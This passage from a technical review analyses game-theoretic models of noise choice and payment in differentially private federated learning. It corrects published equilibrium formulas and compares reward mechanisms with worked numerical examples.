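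Hong and Duan also conclude, in their Proposition 3, that the price of anarchy has no upper limit. They assume inverse-variance weights and take the worst case over every parameter of the model, including the number of clients and their sensitivities. Their result depends on an equilibrium formula that needs checking.

### Testing the formula for inverse-variance weights

With inverse-variance weights, Δ = (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N²)^(−1/2). Hong and Duan's Proposition 2 gives the equilibrium noise as the unique solution of an equation that, without the quadratic error term, is

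κ(1 − α_i)Δ³ = α_i cS σ_i

Since κ, Δ and cS are the same for everyone, σ_i is proportional to (1 − α_i)/α_i, so clients who care more about privacy would add less noise. With the sensitivities of 0.25 and 0.75 used in Hong and Duan's simulations, the less concerned client would add nine times as much noise as the more concerned one. This is the opposite of the result for equal weights and of Hong and Duan's own equations for the case in which every client reports the same sensitivity and the server has to weight them equally.

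The formula comes from setting the slope of the client's cost to zero, but the slope is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum. The harm to client i's accuracy from each further increase in noise falls with the cube of σ_i, because the server gives a noisier update less weight. The privacy gain from each increase falls only with the square. Once σ_i is large enough, adding more noise therefore always lowers the client's cost.

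The second derivative shows where this happens. The formula marks a minimum of the client's cost only if the client supplies at least a third of the total precision. With ten identical clients, each supplies a tenth, so the formula marks a maximum. For the same constants as before it gives σ ≈ 5.62. If nine clients choose that level, the cost of the tenth depends on its own noise as follows:

| Tenth client's σ | Its cost |
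|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 |
| 1.39 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.961 |
| 5.62 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.971 |
| 50 | 0.947 |
| Unlimited | 0.937 |

The tenth client gains by adding either more or less noise, so 5.62 is not an equilibrium. Its best choice is to add much less noise than the others, but even unlimited noise, which amounts to sending nothing, is better for it than the formula's value.

Suppose a client's noise satisfies the formula and the client supplies a share q of total precision. Its cost is (1 − α_i)κΔ(1 + q), compared with (1 − α_i)κΔ/√(1 − q) if it added unlimited noise. The first cost is smaller only if q is at least 0.618. Two clients cannot both supply 62% of the precision, so at most one client contributes anything in equilibrium. The quadratic error term lowers this threshold, but it stays above one half, so the conclusion also holds for the full cost function.

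With ten identical clients, one chooses σ = 1 and has a cost of 1.0, while the other nine add unlimited noise and have a cost of 0.5 each. Any of the ten could be the contributor, and the model does not determine which, though each would prefer it to be someone else. If the clients differ, the one with the lowest α can always be the contributor, and a client cannot be the contributor if another cares much less about privacy than it does.

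Hong and Duan's claim about the price of anarchy still holds after this correction. In the equilibrium with a lone contributor, the ten clients have a total cost of 5.5. The lowest achievable total is 3.16, which requires one client to lower its noise to 0.32 and bear a cost of 1.74 to benefit the others. The ratio of the two totals is 1.74, and for N identical clients it is again (√N + 1/√N)/2. The formula for the social optimum in Proposition 2 has the same flaw as the one for the equilibrium. It puts all ten clients at σ = 1.78, for a total cost of 5.62, which is higher than in the equilibrium with a lone contributor. Hong and Duan's penalty for noisy clients is meant to bring clients to this point.

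One contributor is enough partly because the error term counts only privacy noise. Under the formula, a model trained on one hospital's 1,000 records is as good as a model trained on 10,000 records from ten hospitals, if the total noise is the same. Real hospitals join a federation because training on more records gives a better model. A cost function that included sampling error would give the group a reason to want more contributors.

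### When the server fixes the weights in advance

Proposition 2 is correct under one reading of the paper. Hong and Duan's server cannot see the noise, so it predicts each client's σ_i from that client's sensitivity and computes the weights from the predictions. If the weights stay fixed when a client departs from its predicted σ_i, unlimited noise would ruin the average for everyone, including the client that added it. The client's cost is then convex again, as it is under equal weights.

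The first-order condition is the same whether the weights are fixed or follow the clients' actual noise, because inverse-variance weights already minimise Δ and a tiny shift in them has no first-order effect on it. With fixed weights, the solution of Proposition 2 is therefore a real equilibrium. Hong and Duan use fixed weights later in the paper, when they study clients who misreport their sensitivities and need separate symbols for predicted and actual noise. But in their cost function for Proposition 2, the weights follow the actual noise. They leave the proof to an online technical report, and the preprint has only one version, from February 2023.

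Fixed weights also explain the strange order of the noise levels. The server expects little noise from a client with α = 0.75, so it gives that client 81 times the weight of a client with α = 0.25. With that much weight, the client's noise would do so much damage that the client adds little, as the server expected. The hospital most concerned about privacy would therefore have by far the most influence on the model.

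This equilibrium depends on the server keeping the weights fixed. If the server recomputes them from the noise that clients added, and the clients respond to the new weights, the ratio between two otherwise identical clients' weights rises to the power 4/3 at every update. A client that starts with 10% more weight than another has 5.4 times as much after ten updates and more than 1,200 times as much after fifteen, so the federation drifts towards a single contributor. A server that estimates noise from the uploads, as Malekmohammadi and colleagues' algorithm does, would therefore undermine the equilibrium.

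For the group, though, a lone contributor may be better than equal weights. With 16 identical clients, the total cost is 8.5 when the weights depend on the noise and fifteen clients free ride, compared with 17 when the weights are equal and the server averages in noise from all sixteen. The noise in the model is also half as large with the lone contributor.

Many federations would limit the noise. *WinFLoRA* (2026), a method for jointly fine-tuning language models, weights clients by inverse noise and lets them choose their noise again in each round. It proves that an equilibrium exists, and its experiments limit σ to at most 0.1. In the example with ten clients, a loose limit makes the model worse than no limit because it changes who contributes. With no limit, one client contributes and the combined noise is 1. If σ can be at most 4, all ten clients choose 4, because the other nine already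 provide enough precision that no client gains by adding less noise. The combined noise is then 1.26. A limit of 2 lowers it to 0.63.

### The shape of the privacy cost

The result that only one client contributes depends as much on how Hong and Duan measure privacy loss as on the weights. Their measure, cS/σ_i, is proportional to the square root of precision, so each further unit of precision adds less privacy loss than the one before. Total privacy loss is therefore lower when one client supplies all the precision than when ten share the task, and each client prefers to supply either all of it or none.

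Hu and Gong's measure, ρ_i, is linear in precision, so each unit of precision adds the same privacy cost. A client adds precision until the next unit is worth less to it than that cost. If clients differ, those with the lowest privacy cost relative to their interest in the model continue longest, and the others contribute nothing. If all clients are identical, only their total precision is determined, and any division of it among them is an equilibrium. The total does not depend on the number of clients.

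If the cost of precision is convex, each unit costs more than the last. The first unit costs almost nothing, so every client contributes a little precision.

The following table varies only the privacy cost. It uses Hong and Duan's error term, identical clients, weights that depend on the noise, and the same constants as before.

| Privacy cost | Who contributes | Δ with 1 client | Δ with 10 clients | Δ with 100 clients |
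|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, 1/σ | One client | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear, 1/σ² | Any division of a fixed total | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Convex, 1/σ⁴ | Everyone | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

In the first two cases, the other 99 clients do not improve the model's accuracy. In the third they do, but much less than they could, because each client raises its noise from 1.32 when it is alone to 5.25 when there are 100 clients. If all 100 kept their noise at 1.32, Δ would be 0.13.

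*Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) had already studied the convex case in a simpler setting. People each hold one private number, such as a test result, and add noise to it before giving it to an analyst. The analyst knows how much noise each person added and weights the numbers accordingly. Each person has a penalty for lost privacy, which is strictly convex in the precision of the number they give, and a penalty for the inaccuracy of the final estimate, which is the same for everyone.

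They proved that exactly one equilibrium gives a usable estimate. The proof uses a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a person's own cost whenever that person changes their noise. Minimising it is the same as finding an equilibrium, and with convex costs it has only one minimum. Hong and Duan's cost is concave, so the proof does not cover their game.

Ioannidis and Loiseau also found useless equilibria. One person's number is not enough to estimate a model with two or more parameters, so if everyone else withholds theirs, no one gains by contributing. This does not happen in Hong and Duan's game, because a hospital's update covers every parameter of the model. For the usable equilibrium, Ioannidis and Loiseau bounded the loss from selfishness. If the privacy cost is proportional to the k-th power of precision and the estimation cost is the sum of the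 variances, the total cost for n people is at most n^(1/(k+1)) times the minimum. The bound is largest for linear costs (k = 1), where it equals √n.

Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources*, studied how the estimate changes as the number of people, n, grows, and named federated learning as one application. In their model, people know their own attributes but only the distribution of everybody else's. If the cost of providing data is proportional to the p-th power of its precision, and the estimation cost is proportional to the variance of the estimate, then in equilibrium each person's precision shrinks as n^(−2/(p+1)) and the variance of the estimate as n^(−(p−1)/(p+1)).

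For p = 2, going from one person to 100 cuts the variance to about a fifth, whereas it would fall to a hundredth if people did not react to each other. For p = 1, the variance does not fall however many people take part. Least-squares estimates normally approach the true value as the data grow, but Roussillon and colleagues show that free riding is enough to prevent this. As p grows, the outcome approaches the one without strategic behaviour.

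Their results also apply to ordinary least squares, which, like equal weighting, ignores how noisy each number is. With this method, one person with a high privacy cost can make the estimate arbitrarily bad, as in the two-client example above. Weighting by precision protects against this.

Precision weights minimise the noise in the estimate when noise levels are fixed, but they are not always the best choice when clients choose their noise in response to the weights. Ioannidis and Loiseau claimed to prove that no other linear unbiased rule could give a better estimate in equilibrium. Later work found that this result can fail, as Roussillon and colleagues report. Precision weights are still nearly the best when clients' costs are convex, because another linear unbiased rule could improve the estimate by at most a constant factor that does not grow with n.

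It is hard to say which shape of privacy cost fits a hospital. Privacy accounting alone gives a linear cost if the hospital counts ρ and a concave one if it counts ε. A convex cost must come from what a leak would do to the organisation, for example if small risks are easy to accept but a regulator would punish a large one. A hospital whose lawyers have set a maximum privacy budget is the extreme convex case, with no cost for more precision below the maximum and a prohibitive cost above it. Such hospitals would all contribute at their limit, and the free-rider problem would largely disappear. If lawyers set budgets this way in practice, models in which clients weigh every unit of privacy overstate the noise they add.

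*A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (2015) uses almost the same game for estimating a population average, with strictly convex privacy costs. Each person gives less precise data as the group grows. Even with these costs, an analyst can get a more accurate estimate without paying anyone by setting a minimum precision for everyone who takes part.

### The model as a public good

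In all these games, clients contribute to a public good. Tang and Wong, in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, explain that organisations' contributions to training are, like radio broadcasts, non-excludable and non-rivalrous. An organisation that does no work still receives the global model, and one organisation's use of the model leaves no less of it for the others.

In cross-silo learning among organizations such as hospitals or banks, nobody pays the clients by default because the server only coordinates the training. It doesn't own the model or earn revenue from it, so any payment has to come from the other members. By contrast, a company that trains a model on people's phones owns the result and can pay for contributions.

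In Tang and Wong's model, clients choose how much computing power to devote to training. The server waits for the slowest client in each round, and a deadline limits the total time, so the slowest client determines the number of rounds and the others gain nothing by being faster. Noise under equal weights works in a similar way, since the noisiest client can dominate the average whatever the others do. Under inverse-variance weights, the clients' precisions add up, so one client that adds little noise can make up for many that add a lot, which makes it easier for clients to rely on each other.

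The same pattern appears when clients choose how much local training to do, as in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021). Clients for whom the model is worth little compared with their computing costs do no training and use the model the others train. If no two clients have the same ratio of model value to computing cost, there is only one equilibrium.

In *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2022), clients choose how many of their records to use, and the federation divides the profit from the model among them. If the privacy cost is convex in the number of records, an equilibrium exists, and a client never contributes more when it is more sensitive to privacy. This is the expected ordering, and it is the reverse of Proposition 2. Using fewer records is not the same as adding noise, so the comparison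 is indirect, but the differences in cost shape and weights are enough to explain the conflict.

According to the review of earlier work in *JSAM* (2026), studies of cross-silo models commonly find that selfish privacy choices lead to equilibria worse than the social optimum, and researchers design incentives to move clients away from them. The size of this inefficiency is much less settled because it depends on the weights and the shape of the cost.

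### Large groups and clients that imitate

An exact equilibrium is hard to compute for a large group of differing clients because each must predict the choices of all the others. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a mean-field game, which replaces the other clients with a single population statistic. Each client chooses its privacy budget in response to this statistic, so the equilibrium stays computable for any number of clients. In experiments on regression and handwritten digits, the method matched the balance between privacy and accuracy of a baseline that treats all clients alike, while giving each client its own privacy guarantee.

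Mean-field approximations work best when no single client matters much. This can be a poor assumption for ten hospitals, because each hospital's effect on the model is its main reason to limit its noise when nobody pays it. The equilibrium noise of 8 in the 16-client example depends on every client considering the small harm its own noise does to it.

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that clients calculate at all. Clients copy strategies that do better than average, so these strategies spread. Suppose the 16 clients can choose between σ = 2 and σ = 8. Everyone receives the same model, so in any given round the two groups differ only in their privacy loss, which costs 0.25 for the first group and 0.0625 for the second. The noisier clients are always better off by 0.1875, whatever the others do. If x is the share of clients with low noise, the standard equation for such dynamics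 is

dx/dt = −0.1875 · x(1 − x)

If 90% of clients start with low noise, that share falls to 50% after about 12 units of time and to 10% after about 23. Eventually every client uses σ = 8 and has a loss of 1.0625 instead of 0.5. If a noisier option were available, the clients would switch to it, because they imitate others without counting the harm their own noise does to them. Clients who calculated their own best choice would stop at σ = 8.

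This holds for every aggregation rule and every shape of privacy cost, as long as all clients receive the same model and value it equally. When clients imitate one another, low noise can persist only if those who add less noise get something the others do not, such as a larger share of a reward pool or a better model.

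## How can a server pay clients to add less noise?

Money is the simplest reward a server can offer for low noise. Paying for low noise is easiest when the server knows how much noise each client adds, for example because the server's own software sets it on every device. Hu and Gong assume this in their model of phone users.

### Sharing a fixed reward

Each client chooses a privacy budget ρ_i, and the server divides a total reward R in proportion to these budgets. If P is the sum of all budgets, client i's utility is

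U_i = Rρ_i/P − v_iρ_i

Economists call this kind of competition a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. A client that raises its budget gets a larger share, but it also enlarges P, so every unit of budget earns less than before. The client stops where the extra payment equals the extra privacy cost:

R(P − ρ_i)/P² = v_i

U_i is concave in ρ_i, so this point is a maximum. If the other clients offer P_−i between them, solving for ρ_i gives client i's best response:

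ρ_i = √(R · P_−i/v_i) − P_−i

The client stays out if this is not positive, which happens when R ≤ v_iP_−i.

In an equilibrium, all participants give their best responses at once. The stopping condition can be rearranged to ρ_i/P = 1 − v_iP/R, which is client i's share of the reward. The shares of the k participants add up to 1. If W is the sum of their privacy cost rates, then k − WP/R = 1, and therefore

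P = (k − 1)R/W and ρ_i = P · (1 − (k − 1)v_i/W)

These formulas are simpler in terms of the average payment per unit of budget, q = R/P = W/(k − 1). Client i's share of the reward is 1 − v_i/q, so a client takes part only if its cost rate v_i is below q. Its utility is R times the square of its share.

Suppose R = 10 and four clients have cost rates of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. The fourth stays out. For the other three, W = 4.5, P = 4.44 and q = 2.25. The last column of the table shows the noise level for each budget, assuming 500 rounds and a sensitivity of 0.002.

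| Client | v_i | Budget ρ_i | Payment | Privacy cost | Utility | Noise level σ_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.47 | 5.56 | 2.47 | 3.09 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none sent |

To check client 1, the others offer 1.98 between them, and √(10 × 1.98/1) − 1.98 is 2.47, as the table has it.

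If the server doubles R, every budget doubles and every noise variance halves, so the noise levels fall by a factor of √2. The shares stay the same.

### Who takes part

Hu and Gong give a short algorithm for finding the participants. It sorts the clients by cost rate, starts with the two lowest, and admits the next client as long as that client's rate is no higher than the price the current group would get. With clients 1 and 2 alone, the price is 2.5/1 = 2.5. Client 3 has a rate of 2, so it joins, and the price drops to 4.5/2 = 2.25. Client 4's rate of 5 is above that, so the search ends. Earlier members never want to leave when another joins, because the new price is an average of the old price and the newcomer's rate, and both are at least as high as the earlier members' rates.

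At least two clients always take part. If only one did, it could collect the whole reward with an arbitrarily small privacy budget, and any other client could then profit by offering a slightly larger budget.

The price q does not depend on the reward R, so raising R buys more from the clients who already take part but never attracts client 4. If the server needs client 4's data, perhaps because it includes patients missing from the other clients' data, it has to pay client 4 in some other way.

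The server also pays clients more than their privacy loss costs them. In the example, it pays 10 for privacy losses worth 5.68, and the clients keep the remaining 4.32. This surplus shrinks as more clients compete. Together, k identical clients keep R/k, which is half the reward for two clients and a tenth for ten.

### How much the server offers

In the first stage, the server chooses R with these responses in mind. Hu and Gong measure its utility as the value of the model's accuracy minus the reward:

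U_s = λA − R, with A = ½[1 + exp(−average of ln(1 + dη²σ_i²))]

The weight λ is the value of perfect accuracy to the server, and the average is over the participants. A is 1 if nobody adds noise. As the noise grows, A approaches 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing between two equally common classes.

Because every ρ_i is proportional to R, U_s depends only on R. It is concave in R, so the server can find the best reward by a simple numerical search. With Hu and Gong's settings (λ = 20, d = 1,000, η = 0.1, T = 500 and 1,000 data points per client), the best reward for the four clients in the example is about 0.89, and the formula gives an accuracy of 94.9%. A reward of 10 would raise accuracy to 99.5% but leave the server worse off than paying almost nothing. That reward would be best only if λ were about 1,980.

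Hu and Gong state that U_s approaches 0 as R approaches 0. Their formula gives λ/2 instead, because random guessing still has an accuracy of 0.5. The best reward is still unique, but a server that values accuracy very little may do best by offering nothing. Hu and Gong also drop the factor L² when they substitute the noise level into the formula, which makes no difference if L = 1.

### What the simulations cover

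Hu and Gong drew each client's cost rate at random between 1 and a maximum. They varied the number of clients from 100 to 1,000 with the maximum at 5, then varied the maximum from 2 to 10 with 1,000 clients. For each setting, they calculated how many clients took part and what the server and the clients gained.

Adding clients raised the number of participants and the server's utility, though by less each time. The clients' average utility fell because they had more competition. With a wider range of cost rates, fewer clients took part, the server's utility fell, and the clients' average utility rose.

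The number of participants grows far more slowly than the number of clients. When the maximum cost rate is 5, the participation rule admits about 8 clients out of 100 and about 23 out of 1,000. With 1,000 clients, raising the maximum from 2 to 10 cuts the participants from about 46 to about 16. With 23 participants, everyone with a cost rate above about 1.09 stays out, so the trained model learns only from the 2% of people who mind privacy loss least. The analysis has no measure of data reliability, although Hu and Gong describe their mechanism as selecting the users most likely to provide reliable data. All clients have the same number of data points and differ only in their cost rates. If people who care little about privacy also differ in what they type or in how healthy they are, the trained model will reflect those differences.

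In these simulations, Hu and Gong calculate accuracy from the formula for A instead of having clients train a model. They chose the formula for its shape and did not fit it to any training results. The simulations show how the game behaves if the formula is right, but they cannot show how much accuracy a given reward would produce.

### What the noise bound leaves out

The formula for A also leaves out part of the benefit of averaging. When Hu and Gong bound the harm from noise in one round, they replace the squared length of the average noise with the average of the squared lengths. For independent noise, this overstates the harm by a factor equal to the number of participants. In the example, the three clients' squared noise averages 1.035, but the squared noise in the averaged update is only 0.345. Their formula gives the same accuracy for 100 clients with a noise level of 0.045 as for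 one such client, although averaging the 100 updates cuts the noise level to a tenth.

The error also affects the reward. If the formula used the noise in the averaged update, the best offer in the example would be 0.55 instead of 0.89, and the server would expect an accuracy of 97.1%.

Equal weighting also causes a problem in training, because a client whose cost rate is just below the price joins with a tiny budget and therefore adds a great deal of noise. Suppose client 3's rate were 2.45 instead of 2. It would still join, offer a budget of 0.04 and collect about 0.10 of the reward of 10. The server would give its update the same weight as the other two, and the average would have eleven times the noise variance of an average of clients 1 and 2 alone. Even at client 3's original rate of 2, the noise variance would be 25% lower if the server invited only clients 1 and 2 and offered them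 the same reward of 10.

Weighting by precision removes the problem. When all clients have the same number of records, precision is proportional to ρ_i, so the noise in the weighted average depends only on the total budget P. Including client 3 raises P from 4 to 4.44, so client 3 is now worth inviting.

### A fixed price instead of a fixed total

The server could instead offer a fixed price r for each unit of privacy budget. With Hu and Gong's linear costs, a client whose unit cost v_i is below r would profit from every unit and want to add no noise, while a client with v_i above r would offer nothing. The server therefore needs to cap each client's budget. At a price just above 1.5 and a cap of 3.33, clients 1 and 2 would both offer the maximum, and the server would get a total budget of about 6.67 for a payment of 10, compared with 4.44 from sharing a fixed reward of the same size.

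To set such a price, the server needs a good estimate of the clients' costs. At a price of 0.9, no clients would join. At 2.1, three clients would offer 3.33 each, and the server would pay 21 in total. With a shared reward, the server always knows what it will spend, some clients always take part, and competition sets the price.

Hu and Gong mention quadratic costs, v_iρ_i², as an alternative. A fixed price r then works without a cap, and client i offers r/(2v_i). If the server spends 10 on the same four clients, it can pay 2.91 per unit and get a total privacy budget of 3.44, compared with 2.88 when the clients share the reward. All four clients take part under either rule, as is usual with convex costs. The server gets more with a fixed price because a client can offer more without lowering the price it receives for the rest. The difference shrinks when there are many similar clients, since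 each then has little influence on the price.

The two rules also differ when the server measures noise badly. If it overestimates client 2's privacy budget by 20%, that client's payment from the shared reward rises from 3.33 to 3.75, and the increase comes entirely from the other two clients' payments. Under a fixed price, the server would overpay. *Privacy Utility Trade Off in Federated LLM Fine Tuning* includes such estimation errors, along with a limit on the server's spending, in a game where the server pays each data owner individually to reduce their noise while they jointly adapt a large language model. It derives an equilibrium for clients who know each other's characteristics. For clients who don't, it uses reinforcement learning, so that the clients and the server learn by trial and error how much noise to remove and what to pay for it.

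All these rules fail if a client can add more noise than it reports. Hong and Duan assume clients can do this and design a penalty that does not require the server to verify the noise.

### Paying for privacy or for precision

Hu and Gong's server pays for the privacy that clients give up, which is not the same as paying for a better update. For a client with m_i records and a sensitivity of 2/m_i, the noise variance needed for a given budget is

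σ_i² = 2T/(m_i²ρ_i)

A hospital with 3,000 records can offer nine times the precision of a hospital with 1,000 for the same privacy loss. Under Hu and Gong's rule, both would receive the same payment.

If the server shared the reward in proportion to precision instead, the same game would apply with v_i replaced by v_i/m_i². Suppose client 4, whose cost rate is 5, has 3,000 records and the others have 1,000 each. With m_i in thousands, client 4's effective rate is 5/9, or 0.56, the lowest of the four. It now takes part and receives 6.36 of the 10, while client 1 receives 3.45, client 2 receives 0.18 and client 3 drops out. Client 4 gives up a privacy budget of only 0.46, which costs it 2.31. Total precision is 47% higher than before. The client that cares most about privacy becomes the main contributor because each of its many records has less influence on its update, so it needs less noise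 for the same privacy.

More records also reduce sampling error, but most payment schemes reward either data or low noise. *FEDBUD* (Liu and Wang, 2026) rewards both. The server sets the payments, and each device chooses how much data to use and how much noise to add. Liu and Wang solve this two-stage game with a mean-field estimate of the other devices' choices and a virtual queue, a running count of how far a long-term limit has been exceeded. They report that the method performs very well on real datasets.

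### Choosing clients, rounds and payment together

Hu and Gong's server chooses only R. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, and any client may join. *Collaboration in Federated Learning With Differential Privacy* (2024) lets the server choose the set of clients, the number of global rounds and the payment together. It derives how several client characteristics, including computing costs, affect convergence, then solves the Stackelberg game and gives an approximately optimal algorithm for the server's three choices. In experiments on real datasets, the algorithm did better than the alternatives.

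The server's choices of reward, number of rounds and which clients to admit depend on each other. A larger reward leads clients to choose larger privacy budgets, which makes extra rounds worthwhile, but extra rounds leave less of each budget for each round. Admitting another client changes the price, and therefore every client's budget.

The convergence bound for strongly convex losses can quantify this. The table uses the earlier values (1,000 parameters, η = 0.1, L = 1, μ = 0.1, a starting gap of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.002) and equal weights. For each reward, it shows the best number of rounds and the resulting bound on the gap, with clients 1 to 3 and with clients 1 and 2 only.

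| Reward R | Rounds, three clients | Bound, three clients | Rounds, two clients | Bound, two clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 255 | 0.240 | 285 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 328 | 0.146 | 357 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 399 | 0.086 | 428 | 0.069 |
| 40 | 470 | 0.049 | 499 | 0.039 |

Each doubling of the reward adds about 70 rounds. If each unit of the gap costs the server 200, it would offer a reward of about 16 to three clients, for a total cost of 36.4, or about 14 to two clients, for a total of 32.2. Leaving out client 3 is therefore cheaper, and it changes both the reward and the number of rounds. With precision weights and a reward of 10, including client 3 is better, because the bound is 0.106 for three clients and 0.114 for two. Neither calculation counts the benefit of client 3's extra records, which would favour including it.

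With four candidate clients, a server can try every possible group. Thirty candidates form more than a billion groups, each with its own best reward and number of rounds, so an approximate algorithm is useful.

*COSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) gives the server the same three choices but adds protection against malicious clients, which may send updates that damage the model. Honest clients test each new global model on their own data and raise an alarm if it seems corrupted. The server divides the reward by a contest like Hu and Gong's, but it pays for data and for accurate alarms. Each client chooses its noise, the number of records it uses per training step, and when to raise an alarm. Xie and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium and report lower total costs for the server than with existing methods.

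They also point out that strong noise hides the quality of an update, so the server has trouble telling whom to reward. This matters most when the server pays for results, such as improved accuracy, rather than for the noise level.

Their scheme is also inconsistent about the order of moves. In the game, the server commits to the reward, the choice of clients and the number of rounds before the clients act. In their description of training, it calculates all three after the clients have sent their updates and alarms. Once the server has the updates, it gains nothing from paying for them, and clients who foresee this will not lower their noise. A server that wants to pay afterwards needs a contract, or a reputation worth protecting, to make its promise believable.

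### When the clients are organisations

Unlike phone users, hospitals and banks have to fund any payments themselves, because the server usually earns nothing from the model.

If the server knows how much noise each client adds, it can charge each client for the harm its noise does to the others. In the earlier example, 16 identical hospitals with equal weights each choose σ = 8 when nobody pays them, although σ = 2 would be best for the group. At σ = 2, one more unit of noise from one hospital lowers its own accuracy by 0.0078 and the accuracy of the other fifteen by 0.117 in total. The server therefore charges 0.117 per unit of noise. Each hospital then bears the full harm of 0.125 per unit, which equals its privacy gain at σ = 2, so it chooses σ = 2.

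Each hospital pays 0.234, and the server divides every payment equally among the other fifteen, so each hospital gets back as much as it pays. Its refund depends only on the others' noise, so the refund does not weaken its incentive to add less noise. Its total cost falls from 1.06 to 0.50.

A shared reward would work less well here than the charge. Suppose each hospital paid 0.125 into a common fund of 2, which the server divided in proportion to precision. At σ = 2, a small change in noise would have the same effect on a hospital's payment as under the charge. But if one hospital cut its noise to 0.5, it would collect more than half of the fund and its cost would drop from 0.50 to 0.34, so σ = 2 is not an equilibrium. Because the privacy measure cS/σ is concave in precision, a hospital gains by adding far less noise than the others. Under Hu and Gong's linear cost, this scheme has a stable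 outcome.

The charge of 0.117 also depends on how much each hospital values privacy and accuracy, which only the hospitals know. If hospitals differ, a server designed to get the best outcome for the group has to ask them, and they may not answer honestly. Hu and Gong's server has the same problem because it needs every v_i to choose R. Hu and Gong say clients must report v_i but do not examine whether clients would do so honestly. Auctions and contracts can give clients a reason to report honestly.

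The closest published treatment of organisations that choose their own noise is *Game Analysis and Incentive Mechanism Design for Differentially Private Cross-silo Federated Learning* by Mao, Ma, Liao and Chen (2024). According to Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, it models privacy-aware organisations in a multi-stage game and analyses how their behaviour affects the model, especially its convergence rate. The server allocates rewards that encourage organisations to choose suitable noise levels. Nguyen and colleagues add that this mechanism ensures truthful reporting and aims to maximise total welfare. The mechanism therefore addresses both problems that the hospital example separates, setting the right payment and learning what the hospitals value.

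Nguyen and colleagues object that mechanisms like the one by Mao and colleagues leave out competition between clients. Private clinics in the same city may train a model together and then compete for the same patients. A clinic that lowers its noise improves its rivals' model as well as its own, so a payment that only compensates it for lost privacy will be too small.

The CoCoGen+ framework uses payments between clients. Its clients choose how much synthetic data to generate, not how much noise to add, but the payment rule could apply to either. In each pair of clients, the one whose locally trained model has the higher error pays the other. The payment is proportional to the difference in error, to how strongly the two compete, and to a compensation rate ξ. The payments sum to zero across all clients.

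The effect of the compensation depends on the gap between ξ and φ, the amount a client loses per unit when its contribution strengthens a competitor. Summed over its competitors, the client's remaining reason to hold back is

θ = sum of (competition intensity) × (φ − ξ)

If ξ = 0, the client bears the whole loss. As ξ rises towards φ, θ falls to zero and the client decides as if it had no competitors. In experiments with ten clients and three image datasets, stronger competition led clients to generate less data and lowered total welfare. A higher compensation rate had the opposite effects, and their size varied with the task. Nguyen and colleagues chose the strength of competition for these experiments, but they suggest that a real federation could estimate it from the share of customer groups that two organisations have in common.

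## What changes with many rounds and many different clients?

Hu and Gong's contest has a short solution because it assumes that everyone knows all the cost rates and chooses a budget once. Real training takes tens or hundreds of rounds, and clients do not tell each other how much noise they add.

A client's best choice therefore depends on choices it cannot see. In the contest with a reward of 10, client 1 should offer a budget of 2.47 if the others offer a total of 1.98, 2.07 if they offer 5, and nothing if they offer 10 or more. The others must also choose without seeing client 1's offer.

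The reward and the noise can also change in every round. A client that spends much of its privacy budget early has less left for later rounds, when the server may pay more. The server considers how clients will react when it sets later rewards. If 100 clients each choose a budget for each of 100 rounds, there are 10,000 budgets that all depend on each other.

### Replacing the other clients with an average

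A mean-field estimator replaces all the other clients with one number, such as their average or total budget. The server guesses this number, works out each client's best response to it, combines the responses into a new number, and repeats until the number stops changing, at a fixed point.

If clients take the total budget M as given, the reward works like a fixed price of R/M per unit. As with any fixed price, the method then needs a cap on budgets or a privacy cost that rises faster than the budget. With the quadratic cost v_iρ_i², a client's best response is

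ρ_i = R/(2v_iM)

The four clients from the contest have cost rates of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. If the first guess is M = 2, their responses add up to 5.92. If the server takes 5.92 as the new estimate, the responses add up to 2 again, and the estimate alternates between 2 and 5.92 forever. If the server instead moves the estimate only halfway to the new total each time, it goes from 2 to 3.96, 3.47 and 3.44, where it stays.

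Proving that a fixed point exists does not guarantee that simple repetition will find it. Liu and Wang prove existence for FEDBUD, their mechanism for rewarding both data and low noise. Repetition does converge under their formulas, because the server lowers its payment when the estimate falls. With the values from their experiments, each repetition reduces the error by a factor of about 20.

Yuan and Wang (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning*, propose FedPCS, a mechanism for choosing clients by their privacy budgets. The server calculates the estimate before training and sends it to the clients with the first model, so the clients reveal nothing about their budgets to each other. In the paper's experiments, the estimate mostly settled within five repetitions. However, the calculation uses every client's privacy cost, so the server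 has to know these costs or infer them from earlier training.

### When the average is a good substitute

A client that treats M as fixed ignores its own effect on M and therefore offers too large a budget. The table compares this budget with the exact equilibrium budget for the same quadratic costs.

| Client | Cost rate | Mean-field budget | Exact budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.08 |
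| 2 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Total | | 3.44 | 2.88 |

The total is 19% too high, and client 1's budget is 34% too high because client 1 supplies the largest share. With 25 clients of each kind, the error in the total falls to 0.6%. For N identical clients, the estimate overstates each budget by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)), an overstatement of 41% for two clients, 12% for five and 0.5% for 100. The error depends on each client's share of the total, so having many clients does not help if one of them holds most of the data.

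The approximation thus suits thousands of phones better than five hospitals. It fails completely for unpaid hospitals, because a hospital that took the combined noise as given would add unlimited noise. A small federation also needs the approximation less, since five hospitals that know each other's costs can solve five equations directly.

### Rewards that change from round to round

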